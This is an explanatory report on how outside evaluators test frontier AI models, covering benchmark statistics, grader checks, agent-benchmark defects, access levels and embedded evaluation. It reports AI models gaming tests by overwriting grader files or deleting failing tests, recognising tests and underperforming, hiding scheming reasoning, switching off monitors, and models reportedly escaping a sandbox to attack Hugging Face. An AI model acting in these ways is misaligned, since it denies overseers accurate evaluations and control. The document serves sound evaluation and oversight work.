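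CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that OpenAI said a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. The company also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

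The researchers gave a different account in a four-page letter and separate posts. Korbak said OpenAI gave only a verbal reason, which was the way Korbak communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that Wang had accessed an executive's email. According to Wang, the company had granted that access for recruiting, and its IT staff never acted on a request to remove it. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The letter describes Balesni as careful to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

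The three also denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to *The Information*. They feared that the dismissals would frighten colleagues into silence and give OpenAI an excuse to end or restrict METR's work. METR was still one of the four assessors that signed agreements with OpenAI in November, as Mowshowitz reported.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI had not disclosed a specific violation when the two sides made these statements. The accounts may also conflict less than they seem. Someone whose job is to talk to METR can still send it a document that company policy forbids sharing, and a company can enforce a real policy more harshly against people it finds inconvenient. SB 53 might not protect the employee in such a case, because METR is not among the recipients it lists.

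Korbak's account also shows why a separate reporting line is not enough. Korbak said OpenAI announced at a meeting with the head of safety that it no longer trusted Korbak. Employees who work with outside evaluators need written rules on what they may share, and a named person who can quickly approve doubtful cases. If the company later accuses them of a breach, it should give its reasons in writing and let someone outside the safety team's chain of command hear an appeal.

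### David Robinson's resignation

Two days after news of the dismissals broke, David Robinson announced in The Atlantic that he had resigned from OpenAI. He had worked there for three and a half years, helped draft its safety framework, and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026).

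Robinson criticized OpenAI's whole culture. He wrote that the company releases systems and strengthens the safeguards when problems appear, and that this is no longer careful enough for such powerful technology. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. According to 华尔街见闻's retelling of the essay, Robinson had never met an OpenAI colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe.

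OpenAI replied that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. A spokesperson added that the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*.

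Some evidence supports OpenAI's reply. Constantin notes that in the same week OpenAI shelved the launch of a new Astra model that had failed the company's own safety tests. Internal evaluation can therefore still stop a release at OpenAI, at least when a model clearly fails. Robinson's criticism concerns less obvious cases, where staff move too fast to notice a problem or to design a test that would reveal it. His essay can't prove that this happens often, but few people were better placed to see how OpenAI prepared its safety reports.

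## How should an evaluation be planned and carried out?

Two government documents cover most of the practical steps. NIST, the US standards agency, released a draft of AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, limits the draft to automated benchmarks, in which software gives a model a fixed set of questions or tasks and scores the results. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government safety institutes formed in 2024 under a different name, completed its own guide, *Best Practice*. *Best Practice* builds on NIST's draft and is written for outside evaluators who use existing tests. It still cites AI 800-2 as an initial public draft, so anyone relying on NIST's text should check whether a final version has replaced it.

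### Start with the decision

An evaluator should first ask what the results are for. France's evaluation institute, INESIA, recommends working out who will use the results, for which decision, and which findings would change what they do next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). If no possible score would change what they do, the evaluator can skip the evaluation and save the money.

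Suppose a government institute was satisfied with the safeguards on one model and now wants to know whether its successor is better at finding mistakes in virology experiments. If it is, the institute will ask the developer for stronger safeguards.

The evaluator then has to define what it is measuring, which the Network calls the measurement construct. "Virology knowledge" is too vague, but "finding the error that made a written cell-culture procedure fail" is specific enough to test and makes clear that the test excludes physical laboratory skill. The Network also advises evaluators to measure the parts of a skill separately. To find the error, a model has to follow a long procedure and know the biology, and a single score would not show which of these it had failed at.

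A test has construct validity if it measures what the evaluator set out to measure, and external validity if the results also hold in real use. Multiple-choice questions about failed experiments may lack construct validity, because a model can sometimes rule out three implausible answers without knowing what went wrong. A better set of questions could still lack external validity, since a novice at a laboratory bench might not know which details to tell the model. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) advises benchmark designers to measure "the phenomenon and only the phenomenon", which is difficult. For example, a question that includes a badly formatted table of measurements also tests whether the model can read such a table.

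Automatic scoring makes this problem worse. The Network warns that deciding to automate can lead evaluators to test whatever a machine can easily score, and asks them to make that decision explicitly. For the virology test, the evaluator might accept written explanations and pay specialists to check some of the grading, even though multiple choice would be cheaper.

### Choosing or rejecting a benchmark

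Most evaluators start by looking through public benchmarks, many of which come with free software such as Inspect and Moonshot. The Network recommends reading some of the questions and writing down what each benchmark is meant to measure and how good the evidence is that it does. A benchmark called "advanced virology" might contain mostly textbook definitions. The evaluator should then reject it as a test of advanced knowledge, even if many other people use it.

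The evaluator should also check whether the benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best models score so highly that it no longer separates them. If the old model scores 96%, the new one 97%, and the answer key is wrong on 3% of questions, the evaluator has learned almost nothing about which is better. A very hard benchmark can't separate models either, because they all score near the bottom. Human scores can help with interpretation, because 10% might be poor on one test and better than most experts on another, but the human sample has to be large enough to trust.

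It is harder to detect whether the questions have leaked into a model's training data, and even training on other questions in the same format can raise its score. SecureBio has private questions for comparison. An evaluator without them can reword the public questions, or show the model half a question and see whether it completes the rest word for word.

In July 2026 NIST announced a programme that tests models on data reserved for the purpose (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). It will start with models that handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But private questions can leak during a test, because an evaluator who queries a model through a company's servers gives that company the questions. Providers differ in how long they keep data. The evaluator needs a written promise that the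 company will delete the questions and not train on them.

### How many questions are enough?

Suppose the evaluator chooses a benchmark with 200 virology questions, and the old model answers 140 correctly, a score of 70%. If these questions are a random sample of the ones the evaluator could have asked, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 6 points, in each direction, from roughly 64% to 76%.

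The new model scores 75%, five points higher than the other model. If the two models had answered separate sets of 200 questions, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 4.5 points, so a five-point gap could easily be due to chance. Even if the new model really were five points better, a test of this size would detect the improvement only about one time in five.

Statisticians call this chance of detecting a real difference the power of a test, and often aim for 80%. The number of questions needed for each model is then approximately:

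(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power. The middle bracket is the random variation in the two models' answers, and 0.05 is the gap the evaluator wants to detect. Because the gap is squared, detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many questions.

The evaluator can use fewer questions by giving both models the same ones and comparing the results question by question. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't show which is better, so only the disagreements add noise. If the new model alone is right on 10% of questions and the old model alone on 5%, about 470 questions are enough. If those shares are 15% and 10%, about 780 are needed. If the two models' successes were unrelated, they would disagree on 40% of questions, and pairing would not reduce the number needed.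 Successive models from one developer tend to fail on similar questions, so pairing should usually help a good deal.

Asking each question several times helps, but does not replace adding more questions. If an evaluator asks 200 virology questions five times each, chance has less effect on the score for each question, but those 200 questions still have to represent all of virology. NIST's AI 800-3, a February 2026 report, separates these two sources of variation with statistical models that also estimate each question's difficulty. NIST tested the method on 22 frontier AI models and three common benchmarks, and in many cases it estimated uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

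Repeated runs also show whether a model fails on the same questions each time, which an average score hides. Two models can both score 70%, one by failing the same 60 questions every time and the other by failing a different 60 on each run. The second model is harder for a customer to work around because its failures are unpredictable. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) criticises the draft for treating the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with five runs per task, and found that the same agent often got different results under identical conditions. Accuracy had risen steadily among models released from early 2024 to late 2025, but overall reliability had improved only slightly. The researchers call these findings preliminary because they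 used few benchmarks.

### Settling the rules before seeing the results

The evaluation protocol is the full set of procedures for a test, including the questions, prompts, settings and scoring. In its glossary, the Network recommends preregistration, which means approving the protocol, and even a draft report, before starting work with the model.

Small choices about scoring can change the result a great deal. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving any task on a single attempt, so its average score is 30%. If the evaluator allows five attempts and counts any success, the expected score rises to 83%. If the evaluator counts only tasks the model solves in most of its five attempts, it falls to 16%. The 83% is relevant to a hacker who can keep trying until something works, and the 30% to a customer who acts on the first answer.

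When evaluators compare models, they should score the answers in the same way. The prompts don't always have to match, because a prompt that suits one model may confuse another. According to the Network, the choice depends on the purpose of the test. Evaluators should hold a prompt constant if they are studying that prompt, but may need to adapt it if they are looking for each model's best performance.

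The plan also needs a decision rule, chosen before the scores are known. Suppose both virology models score exactly 70% on separate sets of 200 questions. The 95% interval for the difference then runs from about nine points worse to nine points better. If the rule required stronger safeguards only when the new model was significantly better, the institute would do nothing. If it required them unless the test ruled out an improvement of five points, the same scores would lead to stronger safeguards. An institute that chose its rule after seeing the scores could therefore justify either decision. The second rule is more cautious, and it gives a developer who wants to avoid the safeguards a reason to support a bigger test.

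### Drawing out what the model can do

A model's score depends partly on how hard the evaluator tries to elicit its abilities, for example by giving it clearer instructions, more time to reason, more attempts or better tools. The Network cites work in which the UK's institute found that AI systems succeeded more often at hacking tasks when evaluators gave them bigger budgets. The wording of a request can matter too. The Princeton researchers found that agents often coped well with technical faults such as a server timing out, yet could fail when someone phrased the same instruction differently.

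Evaluators should therefore treat elicitation as a series of experiments, and record each change, the reason for it and its effect. The danger is overfitting, where an evaluator finds a prompt that happens to suit these particular questions and would not help on others. The Network calls it one of the most common and consequential mistakes to adjust the prompts on the same questions that produce the final score. It suggests splitting the benchmark into three:

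- two to five questions for exploring how the model behaves
- 70–80% of the questions for tuning the prompts and settings
- 20–30% for the final score, which the evaluator does not look at during tuning

These shares would leave the virology test with too few questions for a precise final score. A quarter of 200 questions is only 50, and a score of 70% on 50 questions has a margin of error of almost 13 points either way. To keep 1,250 questions for the final score, the evaluator would need a benchmark of about 5,000. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of questions usually matters more. With a small benchmark, it would make more sense to tune on a few dozen questions, or on similar questions from elsewhere, and save the rest for the final score.

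The Network doesn't say when to stop. For a test of ordinary use, the evaluator could stop after the adjustments a reasonably competent customer would make. A test for dangerous misuse should go further, at least to the time, money and skill a plausible attacker would have. Beyond that, the evaluator might stop when several serious attempts in a row have failed to raise the tuning score by more than its margin of error. It should set these limits in advance. If the score is still rising when the money runs out, the evaluator should report the result as only a lower bound.

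Evaluators also have to put comparable effort into each model they compare. If they spend three weeks on a new virology model but test the old one with a standard prompt, a five-point gap between the models' scores might only reflect the extra work.

A model that refuses to discuss viruses will fail many of the questions, whatever it knows. Evaluators should record whether the safeguards were on or off, and any attempts to get past them. To measure underlying ability, they may need a version without the safeguards, which only the developer can supply. Evaluators studying what the public could learn from the released product would leave the safeguards on.

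### Checking the grader

An evaluator can score a multiple-choice test with a few lines of code. Grading written explanations takes judgement, so evaluators often use another AI model as the grader and give it a rubric that lists the criteria for each score. The Network tells evaluators to compare the grader's scores with human judgement on a representative sample of answers.

A grader can agree with specialists on most answers and still distort the comparison between two models. Suppose the new model answers 70% of the virology questions correctly, and the grader accepts every correct answer but also accepts a fifth of the wrong ones because they sound confident. The grader agrees with the specialists 94% of the time, yet it gives the model a score of 76%. If the old model also answers 70% correctly, but its mistakes are less fluent and the grader rejects them all, the evaluator will report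 a false six-point improvement. The evaluator therefore has to check the grader on both models and count wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers separately.

An evaluator who knows the grader's errors can correct for them. Prediction-powered inference combines machine grades for all the answers with human specialists' grades for a random sample. In its simplest form, the evaluator subtracts the specialists' average on the sample from the machine's average on the same sample, then subtracts that difference from the machine's average for all the answers. The corrected score still has a margin of error, which depends largely on how many answers the specialists graded.

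The specialists may also disagree. Two virologists should grade some of the same answers without seeing each other's marks. If they agree on only 80%, the rubric probably needs work, and the evaluator should not expect a machine's grades to match human grades more closely than the virologists' grades match each other.

### Running, reading and debugging

The Network recommends starting with a small run to check that everything works, then alternating between small runs for debugging and larger ones for checking. Besides the usual record of prompts, answers, settings and model version, the evaluator should note the provider, the exact version of the test code and how the grader reached each score. The evaluator should also label each run as debugging, tuning or final, so that no one later mistakes a promising trial run for the result.

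Evaluators should read transcripts, especially of failures and surprising results, to see whether the model misunderstood an instruction, used the wrong format or quietly refused. They should also read ordinary successes. An evaluator who looks for bugs only when a score seems too low will tend to push scores up, because the bugs that inflate scores will remain.

Some of those successes may come from cheating. A model may search for the answers online, delete a failing software test, or find a solution that someone left in the test environment. Evaluators can cut off the internet when the task doesn't need it and use another AI model to scan thousands of transcripts for signs of cheating. They then have to check the scanner's results against human judgments, just as they would a grader's.

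The model may not be running properly. Providers sometimes use a compressed version that costs less to run, or limit how much text it can read at once, and evaluators who run a model on their own machines can set it up incorrectly. The Network suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any big difference. This comparison only checks the setup, since the developer's scores may also be wrong.

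When the evaluator finds a bug, it should record it, fix it, and decide which parts of the test to repeat. If the bug could have affected both virology models, the evaluator has to test both again, even if only one had a suspicious score.

### How badly agent benchmarks can go wrong

Agents are AI systems that use tools and take many steps to finish a task, such as changing a flight booking. Their tests have more parts that can break. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular agent benchmarks. They checked whether an agent can succeed at the task only if it has the skill being tested, and whether a passing grade means that it really succeeded. Seven of the benchmarks had problems with the first, seven with the second, and all ten had weaknesses in how they reported results.

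The table shows some of the largest errors, including those in CVE-Bench, an eleventh benchmark that Zhu and colleagues repaired as a case study.

| Benchmark | Defect | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | On impossible tasks, leaving the bookings unchanged counts as success | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer, programming | The agent can overwrite the files that test its work | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
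| KernelBench, code for graphics chips | The tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | Scores about 31 points too high |
| OSWorld, web-browser tasks | Websites changed after its release, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score 28 points too low |
| WebArena, website tasks | The grader accepts empty answers and ignores irrelevant additions | Scores 1.4–5.2% too high |
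| CVE-Bench, hacking | A command in a database log counts as a successful attack, even if it never ran | Scores 32.5% too high |

On τ-bench, an agent that did nothing, with no understanding of how airline tickets work, scored higher than one built on GPT-4o, a leading model when the benchmark came out. A fairer test would require an agent to explain why it could not make a requested ticket change.

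These figures measure different things. The SWE-Lancer result shows what a cheating agent could score, not that any published score came from cheating. The KernelBench and OSWorld figures come from the output of real systems, so they are better evidence that the defects changed results. Zhu and colleagues chose benchmarks for their popularity, and the benchmarks' makers may since have fixed some of the faults. Still, several errors were far larger than the usual gaps between competing models, and adding tasks would not have removed them.

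Evaluators could have caught some of these defects with little effort. An agent that does nothing should score close to zero, and a program that already has the correct solutions should pass every task. Zhu and colleagues recommend building such a solver and looking closely at odd patterns in early trials. If agents fail easy tasks, the tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard ones, they may have found a shortcut. In trial runs of CVE-Bench, agents kept succeeding at one type of attack because they could reach the target server directly through the test network. Success rates fell by 10% after the researchers blocked that access.

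Grading errors can also distort measurements other than accuracy. The Princeton researchers wanted to know whether agents could tell when they were likely to fail. Some agents had looked overconfident on τ-bench because errors in the answer key caused their correct answers to be marked wrong. When the researchers removed the faulty tasks, almost all the agents scored better at predicting their own failures.

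### When a model recognises the test

An evaluation is useful because people expect the model to behave in much the same way outside it. That expectation is less justified if the model can detect that it is being tested and acts differently as a result. A model might deliberately do badly on questions about dangerous skills, or behave unusually well when someone seems to be checking its honesty.

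Evaluation awareness is most serious when the result is reassuring, because a model can hide knowledge of virology but can't easily fake it. If it correctly diagnoses 75% of the failed experiments, it has the ability whether or not it recognized that it was being tested, assuming it did not cheat. A low score is less informative, because the model might be incapable or might be deliberately underperforming.

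Models sometimes write that a task looks like a test. The Network asks evaluators to report this and discuss how it might affect the result. Suppose a model refuses 98 of 100 harmful requests and mentions a possible test in 60 of the transcripts. The evaluator cannot discard those 60 transcripts and rely on the other 40, because a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. Researchers do not yet have an established way to measure this unstated recognition.

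The evaluator can make a test more realistic by removing obvious clues that it is a test, such as invented company names or an oddly tidy set of files. It can then run the same request with and without those clues. If the model refuses 98% of the obvious tests and 85% of the realistic ones, the clues probably matter, and the lower figure is the better guide to real use. Equal rates are some evidence that the clues do not matter, but both versions may have been recognisable as tests.

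### Protecting dangerous test material

The virology questions and the model's best answers could both help an attacker. Good logging increases this danger because it keeps every successful answer in one place. According to AISI, Canada's safety institute recommends withholding sensitive chemical, biological, nuclear and hacking datasets, along with details of how to get past a model's safeguards.

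Inside the organisation, the evaluator can store dangerous transcripts separately, restrict them to the people who need them, and set a date for deleting them. A programmer investigating a formatting fault, for example, can often use harmless questions with the same structure instead of seeing the dangerous biology. The evaluator should also check where its graders run, since an outside grading service would receive both the questions and the answers.

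Tests of hacking agents also need physical or digital barriers. A sandbox is an isolated environment meant to stop an agent from affecting other computers, but it can fail, as the summer's attack on Hugging Face showed. PYMNTS cites reports that the OpenAI models responsible had escaped from their testing environment. Before a run, the evaluator should try to break out of its own sandbox and make sure that someone who can shut the test down is watching.

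### Questions that automated tests leave open

The Network's guide covers a narrow part of evaluation. It does not explain how to build a new test or interpret the results, although NIST's draft has a section on analysis and reporting. It also excludes several other methods, and the virology example shows why an evaluator may need them. Even if a large enough test had shown that the new model was better at diagnosing failed experiments, the institute would still not know whether an attacker could use that ability.

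Red-teaming tests whether people can get past an AI system's safeguards. It depends on attackers changing their approach as they learn, so a fixed list of questions is a poor substitute. Even if 500 standard attacks fail, a patient expert may find another that works.

A propensity test measures what a model tends to do, not what it can do. For example, an evaluator might check whether an agent with access to a laboratory's ordering system buys restricted materials without asking. The difficulty is creating a situation in which the model has a real choice and does not suspect a test.

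Human uplift studies measure whether people do better with the model than with what they already have, such as an internet search. An evaluator could randomly give half of a group of novices access to the model and compare how many in each half complete a harmless laboratory task. If 20% would succeed with a search engine and 40% with the model, the study would need about 80 people in each group for 80% power. To detect a rise from 20% to 30%, it would need about 290 in each group. Evaluators have to recruit, train and supervise the participants, so these studies cost far more than another run of a benchmark.

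NIST has begun to fill this gap. On 24 November 2026 it published SP 2400-801, a draft on measuring uplift, and asked for comments by 22 February, as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced. ("SI" is the agency's abbreviation for super intelligence.) NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a broader draft from August, which offers a four-stage method for combining different tests of an AI system according to an organisation's goals.

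The Network refers readers to other work on agents, including the checklist by Zhu and colleagues, and its members plan to give agents particular attention in their next guidance. The Princeton researchers also want NIST to include reliability and the severity of failures. They point out that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person who checks its work, but not to act alone. The failures in the remaining 10% could range from wrongly formatted answers to a deleted database.

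## How much must an evaluator see, and should it work inside the company?

Even a well-run test can only support claims about what the evaluator could examine. Suppose a developer claims that its new model never tries to disable the software that monitors it. An evaluator with an ordinary customer account can give the model a reason and an opportunity to do so, then record what it does. But the evaluator cannot find out whether the model disabled a monitor during training, whether staff noticed, or how they responded.

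### What each kind of access can support

| What the evaluator can examine | A claim this can support | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the finished product | Customers who ask in these ways do not get dangerous instructions | What the model can do without its safeguards |
| A version without safeguards | The model fails at this task even when it does not refuse | Whether it is hiding an ability |
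| Visible reasoning | The model passed without writing that it suspected a test | Reasoning it did not write out |
| Model internals | The model behaves the same when researchers suppress its internal signs of recognising a test | Whether the researchers have interpreted those signs correctly |
| Training records | The developer did not reward this behaviour in the runs examined | What the model did after training |
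| Staff interviews | The team followed its stated procedure when an alarm went off | Whatever the staff do not know or will not discuss |

Evaluators don't have to work down the table in order, because they can interview an engineer without using the model. The access in the first row is enough for many questions about a product, but it is a poor basis for a verdict on a whole system, as Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argued. An evaluator who sees only the questions and answers can establish that a model behaved well, but not why it did.

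Visible reasoning is the text many models write to work through a problem before they answer. Developers often hide or summarise it for customers. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a case where access to this reasoning changed how much a result could show. Apollo Research, a British evaluator that studies deceptive AI, led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might cause OpenAI to remove its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, so an evaluator who saw only the answers would have reported a clean result. But in 52% of these samples, its reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a safety test, compared with none in the comparison samples.

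OpenAI has given METR and Apollo reasoning traces in its evaluations since GPT-5, but this access may not stay useful. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the American policy institute IAPS, warns that competition may push developers towards models whose reasoning people cannot read.

A model's internals are the numbers it computes while it produces an answer. Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that outside evaluators need to examine these internals to deal with models that recognise tests. An evaluator could look for a pattern of internal activity that appears in obvious tests but not in ordinary use, suppress it, and repeat the safety test. If the model refused 97% of harmful requests before and 80% afterwards, its good behaviour probably depended partly on recognising the test. The evaluator would also have to suppress unrelated patterns of similar strength for comparison, since any tampering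 with a model can make it behave worse.

Staff can explain what the records leave out. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitor stopped working one weekend, and the evaluator could then search the logs from those two days. The engineer's account alone would be weaker evidence, because employees can misremember and may want to protect their employer.

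### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues link access to the confidence an audit deserves, on a scale from AI Assurance Level 1 to Level 4. At Level 1, the auditor examines particular systems for a limited time and takes much of the company's information on trust. A Level 2 audit also covers how the company is run, draws on more non-public information and relies less on the company's own statements. At Levels 3 and 4, checking becomes increasingly continuous and must withstand attempts by the company to deceive the auditor. Level 4 should be strong enough to support an agreement between governments that do not trust each other.

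The paper treats Level 1 as the best of current practice and a sensible baseline for frontier developers, and recommends Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible and would need new technical methods and more cooperation.

Even an evaluator with an employee's access would not automatically reach the upper levels, because employees see only the systems the company has connected to their accounts. A company that wanted to hide a training run could leave it out of the records the evaluator searches, and honest colleagues in other teams might not know it existed.

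### Protecting secrets on both sides

Deeper access gives more people the chance to leak or steal something valuable. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) divides commercial secrets into two kinds. Diffuse secrets are valuable only in bulk. A competitor could use millions of reasoning traces to train an imitation of the model, but would learn little from ten. Concentrated secrets, such as a design choice that makes training cheaper, fit in a few sentences.

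A developer can protect diffuse secrets by keeping the analysis on its own machines and limiting how much data can leave them. This doesn't work for concentrated secrets, which are short enough for an evaluator to remember. The usual protection for those is a non-disclosure agreement. Apollo points out that financial auditors already handle comparable secrets, as do chip factories, whose clients compete with each other.

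The most sensitive access is not always the most technical. An evaluator can test a model's internals on the developer's computers without receiving a copy of the model, but an engineer speaking frankly could reveal a valuable secret in a minute. Access to a version without safeguards is also dangerous, because anyone who stole the evaluator's password could ask the model for help with a weapon. The developer can reduce this risk by giving named people accounts that expire when the test ends. Testing that version is often the only way to measure a dangerous ability, so the benefit usually justifies temporary, well-controlled access.

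Apollo suggests several ways to start small with training data:

- Find two versions from nearby points in training that behave very differently, and share only the data used between them.
- Practise on an old training run, whose secrets are worth less to competitors.
- Let the evaluator write instructions for an AI grader, which the developer runs on the data before returning the scores.

The last method protects the data best, but it makes mistakes hard to find, and the evaluator has to trust the developer to run the grader properly. Apollo thinks the evaluator would almost certainly need some raw examples to improve the instructions, perhaps those with the highest scores or on which graders disagree most.

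Evaluators have secrets too, such as their private test questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that outside evaluation works well only if it protects both parties' secrets. When the tests run on the developer's computers, the developer also risks running harmful code from outside. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) likewise treat securing remote evaluations as protecting both the evaluator and the developer's data. Before connecting their systems, the two parties need to agree on who can read the tests, the answers and the logs.

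### When access or time runs short

Outside evaluators have had anything from no time before a release to more than 20 working days. Short tests can miss a lot of what a model can do. In a hacking evaluation that OpenAI cites, performance improved by up to 59% when the UK's institute gave models ten times the computing budget, and it was still rising.

An evaluator in this position should at least tell readers what was missing and how it affected the findings. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to publish which access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and what difference this made. This is more useful than a general remark about limited access because readers can see whether the missing item was a minor document or the main evidence.

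Often the evaluator must also narrow its conclusion. Suppose it has five days to find out whether a model deliberately underperforms, without access to the model's reasoning traces. It would do better to report that the model scored the same whether or not it was told that a high score would delay its release than to write "We found no sign of deliberate underperformance", which would be accurate but misleading. The narrower statement leaves open whether the model had recognised the test and behaved accordingly.

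An evaluator should sometimes decline the work because the access offered is too limited. If a government wants to know whether a model can safely run a laboratory, and the developer offers two days with a chatbot, no honest conclusion will help the government decide. Even a careful report could do harm if the developer plans to cite it as proof of outside testing. Before signing, the evaluator can ask what it could still conclude if the developer refused every further request. If the answer is almost nothing, it should insist on better terms or decline.

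### Why testing the finished model can be too late

Apollo Research gives three reasons why testing a model just before its release is not enough. A developer may use the model internally long before then, giving a misaligned model time to escape its controls or corrupt its successor. Many risks depend on the company's monitors and procedures, which are not part of the model. The model may also recognise the final test. Apollo notes that the attack on Hugging Face happened much earlier in development, so even a perfect test of the final version could not have prevented it.

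In its July article on training, Apollo also argues that a scheming model, one that secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, may become harder to detect as training continues. To escape detection, the model has to judge well when to act on those goals, and its reasoning has to be too obscure for people to predict what it would do in other situations. An earlier version might lack one of these abilities.

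Suppose a half-trained model writes that it will give the answer its grader rewards so that training does not change its goals. The developer notices and adds training examples of more honest reasoning, and the finished model no longer writes such things. Either its goals have improved or it has only stopped writing about them, and a test of the finished model may not show which. One such correction is reasonable, but many rounds of them in effect train the model to hide the warning signs.

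An evaluator could test checkpoints, the versions saved during training, to find out when the behaviour appeared and disappeared. It could also inspect the training data to see whether the developer had accidentally rewarded the behaviour, and review a log of what the staff noticed and how they changed the training in response. Apollo expects the log to be easier to share than the data because the developer could redact it. It admits that nobody knows how many such corrections are too many.

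Apollo argues that outside evaluators should do this work even though internal evaluators already can, because internal evaluators are busy with problems that affect the product, and people outside the company have little reason to believe a reassuring answer based on secret evidence. An outside group could also apply what it learned at one company to the next. The work can run alongside training, so it need not delay a release. Apollo wants to carry out these assessments itself, so it would benefit if companies accepted its argument. It also says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and concedes that it is not clear how to test for scheming even with perfect access. These are good reasons to begin with pilots, but not to wait until the science is settled, because outside evaluators cannot develop the methods without access.

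### The promises of September 2026

Embedding means putting outside evaluators inside a developer, with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to it in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" on 12 September. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September also links to posts by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

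Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, they pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that promise without having them work inside the company.

More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan. It sets out five minimum conditions:

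1. Evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control. The developer should not own them, govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on their findings.
2. Developers should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report disagreements with each other and with the staff.
3. Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings and terms, and be able to contact the board directly. Developers should redact only for a limited time, and only to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
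4. Evaluators should have protection from retaliation for unflattering findings, including lawsuits and the loss of funding.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do similar risk assessments, including private conversations with staff. Customers' sensitive data can be an exception.

Some of the signatories work for METR, SecureBio and Transluce, which would benefit from these conditions. But the letter asks for more than embedding, which it describes as a complement to public transparency and wider access for other researchers, not a replacement.

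On the same day, Anthropic announced that Accenture would embed evaluators. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Accenture already had the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. That is hard to reconcile with the letter's first condition, even if the evaluators do excellent work.

### Testing a developer's own claims

Evaluators with access inside a company still need to know what to look for. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and report the results publicly. It also proposes that the findings influence decisions about development and that evaluators have enough resources.

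Apollo applies this method to subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the systems that align or control it or its successors. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), a developer must be able to make four claims with confidence:

- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers.
- Strong tests and attacks do not reveal a tendency to do so.
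- The model never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally.
- The company would detect reasoning about subversion.

If the evaluator finds even one exercise in which the model earned a higher reward by switching off a monitor, the developer has to withdraw or narrow the claim about training. The claim about internal use is much harder to verify. Suppose a company has logs of 10 million internal sessions, and the evaluator reads 3,000 at random without finding an attempt. The 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3 divided by 3,000, or one session in a thousand, so as many as 10,000 sessions could still contain an attempt.

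The evaluator would therefore need an automated monitor to search all the sessions, and would have to test that monitor first. If the evaluator hid 200 staged subversion attempts among the logs and the monitor found 180, its detection rate would be 90%. The chance of it missing all of three real attempts of the same kind would then be about one in a thousand, if its misses were independent. But a model trying to avoid detection would choose methods that the monitor tends to miss. The strength of any claim that subversion never happened therefore depends on how likely the company would be to detect it.

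This approach makes it harder for an evaluator to spend months looking around and come away with only a vague impression. But a developer can choose claims that are easy to defend. Apollo reduces this problem by setting out the claims a developer ought to make. Embedded evaluators should also have some time to pursue things no claim mentions, such as an odd remark over lunch.

### What the companies agreed to

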